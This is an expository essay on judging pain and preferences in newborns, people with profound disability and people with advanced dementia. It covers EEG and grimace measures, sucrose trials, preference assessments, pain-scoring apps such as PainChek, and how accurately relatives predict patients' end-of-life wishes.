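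The template is still imprecise when used to judge one baby. Hartley and colleagues call its sensitivity and specificity "reasonably high", but it gives both false positives and false negatives. Green and colleagues counted a baby as responding if her score passed a threshold that about a fifth of recordings with no stimulus would also pass. Among their more mature babies, 27 of 33 passed it after a heel prick. If there was an even chance that a baby's heel had just been pricked, a pass would raise that chance to about 80%. Averages over dozens of babies are much more reliable, so the template suits drug trials better than bedside decisions.

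Aspbury, Mansfield and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing a standardised approach for the measurement of neonatal noxious-evoked brain activity*, tested whether the measure works at other hospitals, using an analysis fixed in advance. At University College London Hospital, a heel prick produced a response 0.88 larger than a pretend prick in 60 babies. In Exeter the difference was only 0.31 in 31 babies, though still statistically significant. The average response should have been close to 1 at both hospitals, and the team had required its whole range of uncertainty to fall between 0.8 and 1.2. Neither hospital met this requirement. The London average was 1.33, and the Exeter average was 0.92, with a range from 0.74 to 1.22. Differences in equipment or too few babies may explain these results. Until the cause is known, a score of 1.3 at one hospital cannot count as more pain than a score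 of 0.9 at another.

Aspbury and colleagues state that the template does not measure pain directly. *Quantifying noxious-evoked baseline sensitivity in neonates to optimise analgesic trials* used EEG in 92 newborns and reported evidence that paracetamol and gentle brushing of the skin help. A reviewer of that study objected that earlier work had found virtually the same patterns, in both EEG and fMRI, when there was no pain. The comparison with sounds and lights partly answers this objection, but a sound may be less startling than a needle, so a fairer control would be a harmless event that babies find just as startling.

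### Before about 33 weeks

Green and colleagues studied the faces of 105 babies aged 28 to 41 weeks, counted from the start of the pregnancy. Each baby had a pretend heel prick, then a real one that doctors had ordered anyway. For the pretend prick, the nurse turned the device sideways so that it clicked and pressed on the heel but the blade never touched the skin. Observers scored the videos without knowing which prick they showed.

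Overall, 69% of the babies grimaced after the real prick and 24% after the pretend one. Below 32 weeks, the two rates overlapped heavily. The rates began to differ at about 33 weeks, and after 33.9 weeks babies also grimaced for longer after the real prick, typically by about eight seconds.

The brain response developed over the same weeks. Only one of the eight babies under 32 weeks showed the template's pattern after the real prick, compared with 27 of the 33 older than 33.9 weeks. That one may be a false positive, since a fifth of recordings would pass the threshold with no stimulus. The youngest babies more often produced a general burst of activity that also follows touch, light and sound.

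These results do not show that a baby of 28 weeks feels no pain. She may feel pain but have no distinctive way to show it, touch may distress her as much as a needle does, or she may feel neither pain nor distress. Her face and EEG would look the same in all three cases. The newborn in intensive care, delivered fourteen weeks early, is about 26 weeks old, so her nurses cannot yet tell from her grimace whether the needle or the handling upset her. She also has a breathing tube, and Green and colleagues excluded babies ventilated that way. Her doctors have to rely on what they know about needles and nerves, and treat a heel prick as painful whatever her expression.

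### When the face and the brain disagree

After 33 weeks the measures usually agree. Bucsea, Rupawala and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical thresholds in pain-related facial activity linked to differences in cortical network*, explain why they sometimes differ. The signals that move the face and those that reach the cortex travel together up the spinal cord and separate in the brainstem. A newborn's first grimace is probably a reflex, since she cannot yet control her face at will. Her face still gives some information about her brain's response, because among 78 newborns, those whose grimaces were strong enough to count clinically as pain had a different sequence of brain activity from the others. But many babies show a clear brain response with little or no grimace, and Gursul, Hartley and Slater (2019), in *Nociception and the neonatal brain*, report the same in babies under sedation.

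Stress may be one cause. Jones and colleagues took measurements from 56 newborns during a heel prick, although they did not get every measurement from every baby. They divided 28 of the babies into two groups of 14 by the level of cortisol in their saliva. In the calmer babies, a stronger grimace went with a larger brain response (correlation 0.60). In the stressed babies, the correlation was only 0.14.

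But each group had only 14 babies, and a standard comparison of the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.2, so chance could easily explain the gap. The study has better evidence that, across all 28 babies, those with more cortisol had larger brain responses to the prick but did not grimace more. Stress makes pain worse in adults, so it may do the same in babies without showing on their faces. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that stress may instead enlarge the EEG wave without changing the experience.

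A nurse cannot settle this at the cot, but she would be sensible not to take a still face as reassurance when a baby has had a bad week, because the face may be least informative in those babies.

### Sugar before a heel prick

Nurses all over the world put a few drops of sugar water on a baby's tongue before a needle. Moultrie and colleagues cite a review of 74 studies, with more than 7,000 babies, which found that sugar works for short procedures, with babies crying and grimacing less. Almost all of that evidence comes from behaviour and heart rate, so it doesn't show whether the babies feel less pain or only appear to.

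Slater, Cornelissen and colleagues (2010), in *Oral sucrose as an analgesic drug for procedural pain in newborn infants*, also looked at the brain. They randomly assigned 59 newborns to receive half a millilitre of sugar solution or plain water two minutes before a heel prick that the babies needed anyway. Neither the parents nor the staff knew which liquid each baby had received. The main analysis included 20 babies who had sugar and 24 who had water.

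| Measure | Sugar | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Average PIPP score | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Babies whose faces did not change | 7 of 20 | 0 of 24 |
| Average brain response to the prick | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Neither the brain response (p = 0.46) nor the leg reflex differed significantly. Slater and her colleagues concluded that sugar might not be an effective painkiller and that nobody should interpret the lower scores as pain relief. On their reading, sugar quiets the face while the pain continues, a little like a weak muscle blocker.

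Critics replied in an editorial in the same journal that the team had recorded too small an area of the brain, for too short a time, in too few babies. The small number of babies is a serious problem. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a 95% range for the difference between the groups of about 0.05 lower with sugar to 0.09 higher, and the water group averaged only 0.08. The trial is therefore compatible both with no effect and with sugar cutting the brain response by more than half.

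Even if a larger trial found exactly the same average EEG response in both groups, sugar might still help. Pain has a sensory side (sharp, in the left heel) and an unpleasant side, and one can change without the other. Some adults on morphine say they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. The EEG wave appears about half a second after the prick, at one place on the scalp. It may reflect the arrival of the signal but not the unpleasantness that follows over the next minute, which is when a sweet taste might help.

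Gursul and colleagues describe two brain studies that conflict with the 2010 trial. In one, sugar weakened a response over the right front of the brain. In the other, glucose blocked or weakened activity in the cortex after a heel prick. They trust the 2010 trial more because it isolated the part of the response that follows only noxious events. That is a good argument about whether the noxious signal reaches the brain, but a measure that filters out everything else could be the wrong one for judging whether the baby minds.

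*Sugaring the Pill* (2012) offers another interpretation, that sugar is a "compensating pleasure" rather than a painkiller. On this view, the needle hurts the baby just as much, but she enjoys the sugar at the same time. A hedonist would say she is better off, because she feels more pleasure and the same amount of pain. But the sugar would not prevent any harm that the pain does to her developing brain, and a nurse who thought the pain had gone might not try anything that would relieve it.

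Evidence from people who can talk is a limited guide to whether sugar relieves pain in newborns. First10EM's *sucrose is not a pain medication*, a medical blog post, argues that sugar does not reduce pain in anyone who can report it, including toddlers and schoolchildren. That should lower confidence in sugar somewhat, but newborns may respond to sweetness in a way that older children have outgrown. The behavioural effect seems to vary with age even among newborns. In *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling*, an overview of reviews, sugar lowered PIPP pain scores 30 seconds after a heel prick by 1.88 points in premature babies but only 0.87 in full-term babies, and the range of uncertainty for full-term babies just included zero.

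Another test would be whether babies learn to fear the wipe a nurse gives their heel before pricking it. If sugar makes the prick less unpleasant, babies who have had it with every prick should later tense up less at the wipe than other babies do. If sugar only calms the face during the prick, they should come to fear the wipe just as much. The babies would have to be old enough to learn that the wipe comes before the prick. A baby might also relax at the wipe because she expects sugar, so the nurse would have to give sugar at other times too.

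Doctors have to treat babies before these questions are settled. Practical Ethics argued in 2010 that stopping sugar would carry more risk than continuing it, because many trials had found that babies seemed better off with it. Gursul and colleagues point out possible harms from repeated doses, including changes in brain structure in animals. For a single heel prick, it seems reasonable to give sugar and add something that works differently, such as holding the baby against a parent's skin. Stronger drugs can also cause harm. A trial of oral morphine for premature babies stopped early because of serious breathing problems, before it could show whether the drug relieved pain.

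### What else a baby prefers

A baby's preference about pain is the easiest to guess, since almost everyone wants to avoid it. It is harder to tell whether a baby prefers one voice, toy or food to another, and psychologists have devised three main ways to find out.

The oldest method is to show or play two things and time how long the baby looks. ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that run the same experiment, used it to test whether infants prefer baby talk to speech between adults. In a study published in 2020, 67 laboratories tested 2,329 infants aged three to fifteen months. On average, the infants looked longer while baby talk was playing. The average difference was about a third of the usual spread between infants (an effect size of 0.35), which was smaller than expected from earlier studies. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 64% of infants would look longer for baby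 talk and 36% for adult speech.

Those 36% do not necessarily like adult speech better. Seven of the laboratories tested 158 infants a second time to see whether each infant's score was stable. Melanie Schreiner and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.09 between the two sessions, so the first score explained less than 1% of the variation in the second. Looking times can therefore show that infants in general prefer baby talk, but a parent can learn almost nothing from them about her own child. An AI system that inferred one baby's tastes from ten minutes of watching her eyes would have the same problem, however accurately it tracked her gaze.

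Even a reliable measure of looking time would need interpretation, because babies can look longer at something without wanting it. They look longer at things that surprise them, such as a ball that seems to pass through a wall. By about seven months they often look longer at a fearful face than at a happy one, though they presumably do not want more fear. A baby may also look longer at a familiar toy at first, then at a new one once she has seen enough of the familiar one. An observer must therefore make an assumption about why a baby is looking before inferring a preference.

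Sucking tests need a weaker assumption because the baby's own action brings about the result. Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer published the best-known one in 1980. They gave ten newborns, all less than three days old, a dummy connected to a tape recorder. For half of the babies, longer pauses between bursts of sucking turned on a recording of their mother's voice, and shorter pauses turned on another woman's. For the other half, the rule was reversed. Eight of the ten shifted their pauses in the direction that played their mother's voice. A reflex could not easily explain this, since the two groups had to do opposite things to hear her. The method can therefore provide evidence of what a baby wants within days of birth, by showing what she will work for. However, the newborn in intensive care cannot use a dummy while she has a tube in her throat.

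Babies who can reach, usually from about five months, can choose between two objects. These tests look more like adult choice but are easy to over-interpret. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a puppet-like shape helping another up a hill and a third pushing it down. Of the 16 ten-month-olds, 14 reached for the helper, as did all 12 six-month-olds. ManyBabies repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories and analysed data from 567 infants, of whom 49% chose the helper, no better than chance. The original sample may have been unusual, or some detail of the original procedure may have mattered, but a single reach is not enough to establish a baby's moral preferences.

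For a single baby, repetition matters more than the choice of method. A parent who wants to know whether her baby prefers the rattle or the bell can offer both many times on different days, swapping sides because some babies always reach to the right. If the baby picks the rattle 15 times out of 20, chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce a result that lopsided about 4% of the time. The parent still has to check the baby's face once she has the rattle, because reaching is better evidence of wanting than of liking.

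### Software that reads faces and cries

Watching a premature baby day and night is exhausting work, and software could do some of it. A typical system takes video or sound and sorts it into categories such as "pain" and "no pain". It learns the categories from examples that somebody has labelled, so its reliability depends on where the labels came from.

Some labels record what happened to the baby, which nobody disputes. The COPE collection, an early set, contains 204 photographs of 26 newborns during events such as a heel prick, a puff of air or rest. A model trained on these photographs learns to recognise the face that follows a heel prick, but it may learn from the nurse's hand or the way the baby is lying. Including pretend pricks like those of Green and colleagues would help, because they differ from real ones only in the blade.

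Other labels are behavioural scores. One commercial example is PainChek Infant, a phone app that detects six facial movements. Its developers tested it in 2021 on videos of 40 infants having vaccinations, and its scores correlated strongly with those given by people using behavioural scales. This correlation is useful to a hospital that wants the same scores with less work, but it is not evidence that the scores measure pain.

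The labels can also include guesses. When Bucsea and colleagues' coders could see only half of a baby's face, which happened in 15% of trials, they assumed that the other half matched. If the face was out of sight for a few seconds but the cry and body movements stayed the same, they assumed that the expression had not changed either. These rules are sensible for research, and the team reports them openly, but a model trained on the resulting numbers would treat assumed and observed grimaces alike.

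Recordings of babies' cries are often labelled with a parent's opinion of the cause. The Donate-a-Cry collection has 457 recordings that parents labelled with causes such as hunger, tiredness and discomfort. The label is hunger in 382 of them, so a program that always answered "hungry" would match the parents' label 84% of the time. Any accuracy claimed on such a collection has to beat that of always guessing the most common label. In 2023 Marguerite Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues used a more careful method on more than 39,000 cries from 24 babies at home. They inferred the cause of each cry from what the parents did that stopped it. Software could recognise individual babies by their cries, but it picked the right cause out of three only about 36% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Human listeners did no better. Parents at home do much better, probably because they also know when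 the baby was last fed.

Models are usually less accurate on babies unlike those they were trained on. If photographs of the same baby appear in both the training and the test set, the model can score well by recognising the baby. Keeping each baby in only one set prevents this, but all the babies may still come from one ward with one kind of camera, lighting and tape. A hospital needs to know how accurate the model is at a hospital that contributed no training data, with separate results for premature babies, babies with darker skin and babies whose faces are half covered by equipment. Even the EEG template, a single fixed wave with a careful protocol, had an average that differed by more than 40% between London and Exeter.

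More data and larger networks can fix many of these problems, but they cannot correct errors in the labels. A model that perfectly reproduced the facial part of PIPP would score the seven babies in the sugar trial whose faces did not change as pain-free, whether or not the sugar had relieved any pain. In the stressed babies in Jones and colleagues' study, it would miss any pain their faces did not show. Before 33 weeks, it could not distinguish a needle from a touch, because the grimaces it learned from do not differ between the two.

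The danger grows if a hospital uses the model's score to choose treatments. A system designed to lower the score as much as possible would tend to choose anything that keeps a baby's face still, and a muscle blocker would do that better than any painkiller. Designers can guard against this by testing the model on cases where a baby's face should not match its pain. The score should be lower after numbing cream, and it should not indicate pain when a nurse merely holds a baby still. When a drug has relaxed the baby's face, the model should not produce a score.

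## Reading choices and feelings in profound disability and advanced dementia

Someone with a profound intellectual disability who has never spoken and does not understand questions may still reach for a drum or leave it on the table. Behaviour analysts, psychologists who study how consequences change what people do, record such responses in a procedure called stimulus preference assessment. They offer a person the same set of things many times and count the responses to each. *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism* traces the method to a search for rewards that would work with people who speak little. The results are therefore mainly evidence of what a person wants, and only indirectly of what they like.

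### One item at a time

In the earliest version, which Pace and colleagues published in 1985, the tester presents a single item and records whether the person approaches it. Spevack, Wright and colleagues (2008), in *Passive and Active Approach Responses in Preference Assessment for Children*, used this version with three children who could barely move. The tester offered up to 12 activities, including a hand rub, music from *The Lion King* and a green torch, ten times each, and watched for up to a minute after each offer. Reaching or touching counted as active approach, while looking, turning towards the activity or smiling counted as passive approach.

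The children rarely or never reached for anything, but their passive approach responses, such as looking, turning or showing happiness, gave a ranking of activities for each child. One boy responded whenever the tester rubbed his hands and talked to him, and never when the tester held a warm facecloth against them. Most of his responses were signs of happiness, which for him included calming down after being agitated. The other two children mostly looked or turned, which is weaker evidence of liking. The younger boy's top activity was the torch, which the tester shone in his face. He may have enjoyed it, or he may have looked at it because it was the brightest thing in the room.

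### Two items at a time

When items are offered one at a time, someone who approaches everything gets the same score for every item. Fisher, Piazza and colleagues (1992), in *A comparison of two approaches for identifying reinforcers*, offered two items at once, so that taking one meant leaving the other. This separated preferred items from the rest more clearly and better predicted which ones people would work for.

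Suppose staff test the man of forty with a music player, a vibrating cushion, a fan, a drum, a torch and a ball. They first let him try each item so that he can learn what it does. Six items make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. Staff present every pair twice, swapping the sides the second time, which makes 30 trials, with each item appearing in ten. Clinicians in *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency* also used 30 paired trials with six items, after choices from the whole array had given no clear order of preference. The paired trials gave a clear order, with bubbles first and a book last.

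The numbers in this table are invented. The first two columns of figures show his choices if he has no habit of reaching to one side. The last two assume that on half the trials he takes whatever is on his left, perhaps because his right arm is stiff.

| Item | Chosen, out of 10 | Selection rate | With side bias, sides swapped | With side bias, each pair shown once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music player | 9 | 90% | 70% | 55% |
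| Cushion | 8 | 80% | 65% | 70% |
| Fan | 6 | 60% | 55% | 80% |
| Drum | 4 | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Torch | 2 | 20% | 35% | 30% |
| Ball | 1 | 10% | 30% | 25% |

The expected rate for an item is

(1 − b) · p + b · s

where p is its rate without the bias, b is the share of trials on which he simply takes the left item, and s is the share of the item's trials in which it is on the left. Swapping sides makes s equal to 0.5 for every item, so all the rates move towards 50% but the order survives. In the last column, staff showed each pair once and happened to put the fan on the left in all five of its trials and the music player in only one. The fan then comes first and the music player third.

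If he always took the left item, swapping sides would give every item exactly 50%, and staff might conclude that he has no preferences. They should also count how often he chooses each side. With the bias in the table, he would take the left item on about 22 or 23 of the 30 trials, compared with the 15 expected without a bias. If staff find a bias, they could place the items one above the other, or put both within easy reach of his better arm.

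Random choices can also produce a ranking. *Shining a Light on the Challenging Behaviors of Adolescents with Comorbid Diagnoses* classed items as highly preferred if participants chose them on at least 75% of trials. If the man picked at random, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of his six items met that threshold. Repeating the test on other days would reveal a ranking produced by chance. One of the study's four adolescents had no significant correlation between any of his three sessions, so his average ranking meant little. The man's ranking of music against the cushion is also uncertain because it depends on a single choice.

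The ranking depends on which items staff include. *The effect of magnitude on the displacement of leisure items* examined how food displaces other items, testing snacks and leisure items separately before combining the favourites. If staff had added chocolate to the man's set, music might have dropped to second place without his liking it any less.

### Will he work for it?

A man who chooses a fan over a drum may like the fan or just dislike it less than the drum. One way to find out is to include an option that leads to nothing, as researchers did in *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*. Another is to see whether he will make an effort to get the fan.

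Spevack and colleagues gave two of the children a switch that turned on 15 seconds of an activity. The girl pressed it 0.43 times a minute for her top-ranked musical toy and 0.1 times a minute for her lowest-ranked activity, which is about 13 presses in half an hour compared with three. The younger boy pressed it 0.23 times a minute for the torch and 0.27 times a minute for a hand rub, his lowest-ranked activity, so his looking had not predicted what he would work for. He pressed the switch by turning his head, and the researchers ran no sessions in which pressing did nothing, so some of his presses may have been ordinary head movements.

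The method gives clearer results for people who move more, so it fails most often for those who have the fewest other ways to show a preference. *A comprehensive evaluation of reinforcer identification processes* (Green, Reid and colleagues, 1991) found that highly preferred items were likely to work as rewards in training and that other items did not. Spevack and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ivancic and Bailey that found preferred items for all five people who moved a lot, and these items worked as rewards for four of them. The study found preferred items for only two of the ten people who moved little, and the items worked for neither.

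### Asking the carers to predict

Even staff who have washed and fed someone for years can misjudge what that person prefers, so their opinion cannot replace testing. In *Identifying reinforcers for persons with profound handicaps* (Green, Reid and colleagues, 1988), staff opinion did not match the tested preferences of seven people with profound disabilities, and the 1991 study found the same mismatch. Spevack and colleagues asked the children's teacher to rank the activities for each child. She had known the children for three years on average, but the correlations between her rankings and the tests were 0.05, 0.32 and −0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

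The teacher may still have been right. The younger boy's test ranking did not predict his switch presses, so it is a poor standard for judging her ranking. She may also have been picturing the activities in a noisy classroom with other children, whereas the test took place in a quiet room. A fairer comparison would measure how well the teacher and the test each predict which of two activities a child will work for.

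Some people with dementia can still say what they like, so their words can be compared with their choices and their carers' opinions. Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026), in *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, tested four people aged 80 to 96 who spoke in full sentences. Carers mostly named the same activities as the participants, and for three of the four, a favourite in the tests was something they had said they liked. In one exception, a puzzle was among the favourites of a participant called Dorothy, although neither she nor her carers had mentioned puzzles.

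The tests were sometimes wrong too. Dorothy chose a drawing pad and pens but had not used them when the researchers returned. She also kept offering the researchers food and tea and asking what the items cost, and they suspected that she was choosing things to be polite. After they told her that they were not selling anything and that she would not offend anyone, she almost never chose drawing, and then only when it was the last item left.

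Another participant, Anna, ignored most of the items and talked to the researcher. When the researchers gave her ten minutes of conversation before the test and then said they had paperwork to do, she spent an average of 58% of the session with a book she had not touched before. She preferred company to reading, but she preferred reading to sitting beside a busy person. A test that offers only objects would miss her preference for company, so the group home should also offer the man someone to sit with.

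The 84-year-old woman could not follow an explanation like the one Dorothy received. But she may still take whatever a smiling person holds out, so her carers could leave several things within reach and watch from further away. Carers' opinions are most useful for deciding which things to include, and the test can then show which ones the person chooses.

### Signs of happiness

To find out what people like, behaviour analysts count signs of happiness, usually smiles and laughs, and signs of unhappiness, such as frowns and tears. In Bigwood and colleagues' study, all four people showed more signs of happiness in the adapted sessions. Anna's rose from two or three in ten minutes to four or five. These are small numbers, and some of the smiles may have been responses to the conversation.

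Standard lists of signs of happiness miss people who show it in other ways. In *Defining and Measuring Indices of Happiness and Unhappiness in Children*, a study of autistic children, two children smiled and laughed when they were happy, but two others were more likely to jump or run. Most of the children flopped or bounced before they cried, so a carer who waited for tears would notice their unhappiness late. The researchers defined happiness and unhappiness separately for each child, and observers could apply these definitions reliably.

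Even when observers count the signs reliably, the signs may not measure happiness. The World Database of Happiness, a research archive, excluded *A Behavioral Approach to Identifying Sources of Happiness and Unhappiness* (Green and Reid, 1999) on the ground that it used "no valid measure of happiness". That standard may be too strict for people who cannot report how they feel, because there may be no measure that meets it. A practical check is whether a sign predicts something else. For example, the man of forty might rock during music on some days and not on others. If he later works to restart the music only on the days when he rocked, the rocking is probably related to pleasure.

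### Scoring pain in dementia

When carers lift the 84-year-old woman out of bed, she groans and stiffens. Nurses commonly score such signs on a scale. On the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD) scale, they give up to two points each for breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to console, and a total of 2 or more indicates pain. On the Abbey Pain Scale, they give up to three points in each of six areas, including changes in behaviour and physical condition.

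*A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System* (Atee, Hoti and Hughes, 2018) describes an app that adds automated facial analysis to this approach. The app uses a phone or tablet camera to scan the face for three seconds and detects any of nine movements, such as a lowered brow, tightened eyelids or parted lips. The carer then answers yes or no to 33 further items about the voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign adds a point, and the app classes 0 to 6 as no pain, 7 to 11 as mild, 12 to 15 as moderate and 16 or more as severe. The face scan can add at most nine points, so a rating of severe pain requires at least seven from the carer's answers.

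Several of the items are common in people with dementia who are not in pain. If the woman's eyes are closed and her lips parted, and her carer ticks sighing, confusion, unsociable behaviour, prolonged resting and altered sleep, she would score 7, which counts as mild pain, when she might only be tired. The app's definitions may stop some carers from ticking all of these, but the software cannot check their judgement.

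*Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021) tested the app on 22 people in one care home. A researcher used PainChek while a nurse independently used the Abbey scale, 302 times in all. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.82. But repeated assessments of 22 people carry less information than assessments of 302 different people would, and the same two raters did them all. Two of PainChek's developers co-wrote the study.

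Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, compared the same two tools on 103 residents of American nursing homes. Agreement was 93% for no pain, 69% for mild, 75% for moderate and 83% for severe. Repeated PainChek scores were also more consistent than repeated Abbey scores. The predictive value for severe pain was only 38%. The researchers, two of whom work for PainChek, think this was because they rarely saw severe pain.

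Results were more mixed in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025), which included 63 patients with dementia. Two people using PainChek on the same resting patient chose the same pain category 78% of the time. But 86% of all ratings at rest were "none", and two raters who chose "none" that often without looking at the patient would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.15. Another statistic, less sensitive to lopsided ratings, was 0.76, and the raters' total scores correlated at 0.71. So the raters partly agreed about which patients showed more signs of pain, but they agreed on categories largely because they rarely recorded any pain.

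PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of the resting patients, while PainChek indicated it in only 14% of its ratings. Neither figure shows how many patients were in pain, but a hospital that switched from PAINAD to PainChek would investigate pain far less often.

### What agreement does not prove

As with babies' grimaces, two raters can make the same mistake, such as taking an open mouth during sleep for pain. Scores from two tools can also agree because both tools include the same signs. PainChek's developers set its pain categories by comparing it with the Abbey scale, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, found only limited evidence for the Abbey scale itself.

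Scores on these tools rise after carers move a patient, as expected if the movement hurts, for example because of a sore hip. But being lifted can also frighten or tire someone. PainChek scores also rose with a measure of general discomfort that includes breathlessness, so Sampson and colleagues are optimistic when they suggest the rise after movement may mean PainChek can distinguish pain from other discomfort.

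Researchers could check a pain score against patients' own reports, but *Faces of Pain in Dementia* notes that these are often unreliable in the advanced stages. They could still ask people with milder dementia. Of the 62 patients in Sampson and colleagues' study whose dementia severity was known, 24 had mild or very mild dementia, and some of them could probably have said whether they hurt. Applying the result to people with advanced dementia would assume that the disease does not change how people show pain. A trial in people with advanced dementia could avoid that assumption by giving them a painkiller on some days and a placebo on others, without telling the raters which. If the score fell only on painkiller days, and not simply because the drug made people sleepy, it would be tracking something that the drug relieves.

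In its order classifying PainChek's adult version, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) limited the app to supporting trained staff, who must not use it as a stand-alone diagnostic tool. The FDA also warned that falsely low scores could leave pain untreated.

### Adapting the model to one person

Staff who know people like the man of forty often write down what each sound and movement seems to mean. The Disability Distress Assessment Tool helps carers write such a profile for signs of distress. Bigwood and colleagues used an adapted version to decide when to stop a session, though they never had to. Because every person's signs are different, a profile has no standard score and is hard to test on a group, but it can be tested on the person it describes.

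Suppose that the man sometimes makes a low hum, and that his mother says it means he has had enough. In people generally, let us assume, a hum accompanies 60% of activities that the person wants to continue and 20% of those they want to stop. If both are equally likely beforehand, a general model that hears the hum gives a 25% chance that he wants to stop. A model can combine the general rate with his own record as follows:

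personal rate = (k · g + x) / (k + n)

Here g is the general rate, n is the number of similar occasions on record, x is the number of those that included the hum, and k is the number of his own occasions that would carry as much weight as the general rate. In staff records, he hummed before the end of 24 of the 30 activities that he ended by pushing them away, and during only three of the 30 that he kept going. With k at 10, the rates become 26/40, or 65%, when he wants to stop, and 9/40, or about 23%, when he wants to continue. If he hums, there is now a 74% chance that he wants to stop.

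His mother's rule about the hum held up in a test that labelled each occasion by what her son did. If staff had labelled the occasions by the hum, the model would only have reproduced her rule. With ten occasions of each kind and the same proportions, the figure would be about 59%, so a new carer should still ask his mother.

Babicova and colleagues excluded people with Parkinson's disease and people whose faces were partly or fully unable to show expressions, so the results do not apply to these groups. If a patient would score 8 with three facial signs, but paralysis prevents her from showing them, her score falls to 5 and the app's category changes from mild pain to none. An adapted model should treat those signs as unknown instead of scoring them as zero, and rely more on her voice, her movements and changes from her usual behaviour.

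Medication can produce the same error. Pain makes some people with dementia agitated, and doctors may respond with an antipsychotic, which can make the patient sleepy and stiffen her face. Her pain score then falls although her pain has not changed. A model can allow for this if it has the time of each dose and compares the patient with herself at similar times. If there is no record of her without the drug, the model should report any change in her pain as undetermined.

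People can also stop responding because responding has never worked. Someone whose carers have chosen everything for thirty years may leave the music player on the table even though he loves music. If he reaches for things he likes on only 20% of offers, he will ignore a favourite item ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and a model that treats stillness as dislike would then rank it last. Carers should first spend some weeks responding to every small movement, so that he can learn that his movements have an effect. If his choices then become more frequent and consistent, he was not simply indifferent before. If they don't, he may be unable to make the movement, or may want none of what they have offered.

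### Choices that nobody can offer

All of these tests depend on things that staff can offer now and the person can try. Suppose the man's hip is wearing out. An operation would mean several weeks of pain in a strange place, followed perhaps by years of easier walking. Staff cannot let him try each future for 30 seconds and see which he reaches for. If they held out photographs of a hospital and his own bedroom, his reaching for one would show at most that he preferred that photograph.

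They can find out whether he panics when somebody puts a mask near his face, whether walking seems to hurt him, and whose company calms him. These findings matter to the decision, and could lead the hospital to let his mother stay in the recovery room. But they don't show whether he thinks the pain would be worth it, and he may never have formed any view about accepting pain this month for a benefit next year.

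The same is true of the 84-year-old woman. Her carers can learn that she prefers dance music to silence and soup to porridge, and a good pain score might show that her mouth is sore. They would still not know whether she wants antibiotics for pneumonia, or how to weigh her pleasure in the music against her earlier wish. If she refuses every spoonful for a week, they learn that she does not want the food, but not that she wants to die, because she may no longer connect eating with staying alive.

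## Asking relatives and learning from people in similar circumstances

When staff cannot offer a person the choice in question, doctors usually ask a relative what the person would have chosen. The wife of the man from the crash may remember something he said about a film or a dying uncle, but she has probably never heard him discuss feeding tubes, so she has to predict what he would want. Researchers have measured how accurate relatives' predictions are and whether predictions based on statistics about other people would be more accurate.

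### How often relatives are right

Nobody can check the wife's prediction against what her husband wants now, so researchers study pairs of people who can both still answer. They ask one person which treatments he would want if he had a particular illness, and separately ask the other to predict his answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left him in a coma for months, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake, and the question is whether he would want doctors to try to revive him if his heart stopped.

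In 2006 David Shalowitz and two colleagues published a systematic review of the 16 English-language studies that had used this method. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the review. The studies presented 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs, and the relatives and other surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who had not. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

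Part of the error arises because patients change their answers. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that only 70% of preferences about end-of-life care stay the same over time. Suppose that each person has a usual answer, and that everyone departs from theirs at random and equally often. Two answers from the same person would then match 70% of the time if each was the usual one about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70). On that assumption, even someone who knew every patient's usual answer would be right only about 82% of the time, so the relatives' 68% is less bad than it looks.

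### What guessing would score

Random guessing would answer half of all yes-or-no questions correctly, and luck cannot explain the gap between 50% and 68% in a review of this size. Even if each of the 2,595 pairs had answered only one question, chance would rarely move the average more than two percentage points from 50%. Anyone who claims in 2026 that surrogates do no better than chance therefore has to explain why the review is wrong. Prince and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that surrogates misidentify the patient's preferences in one-third to one-half of cases. One-third matches the review, but an error rate of one-half would be no better than chance. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) also distorts the figure by stating that accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, which is actually the average. Relatives do better than that in some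 scenarios and worse in others.

The scoring method can also greatly affect how accurate relatives appear. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over whose partners had taken the same survey. Participants rated on a four-point scale how important 11 things, such as not dying alone, would be to their partner at the end of life. They matched their partner's exact answer on an average of 5.1 items, or 46%. If "important" and "very important" are counted as one answer, and the two negative ratings as another, they were right on 8.6 items, or 78%. Random answers would score 25% by the first method and 50% by the second.

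A coin flip is easy to beat, so a better comparison is a base-rate guess, which gives everyone the most common answer. One national survey found that 75% of American adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Answering "no" for everybody would be right 75% of the time, without any knowledge of the patient.

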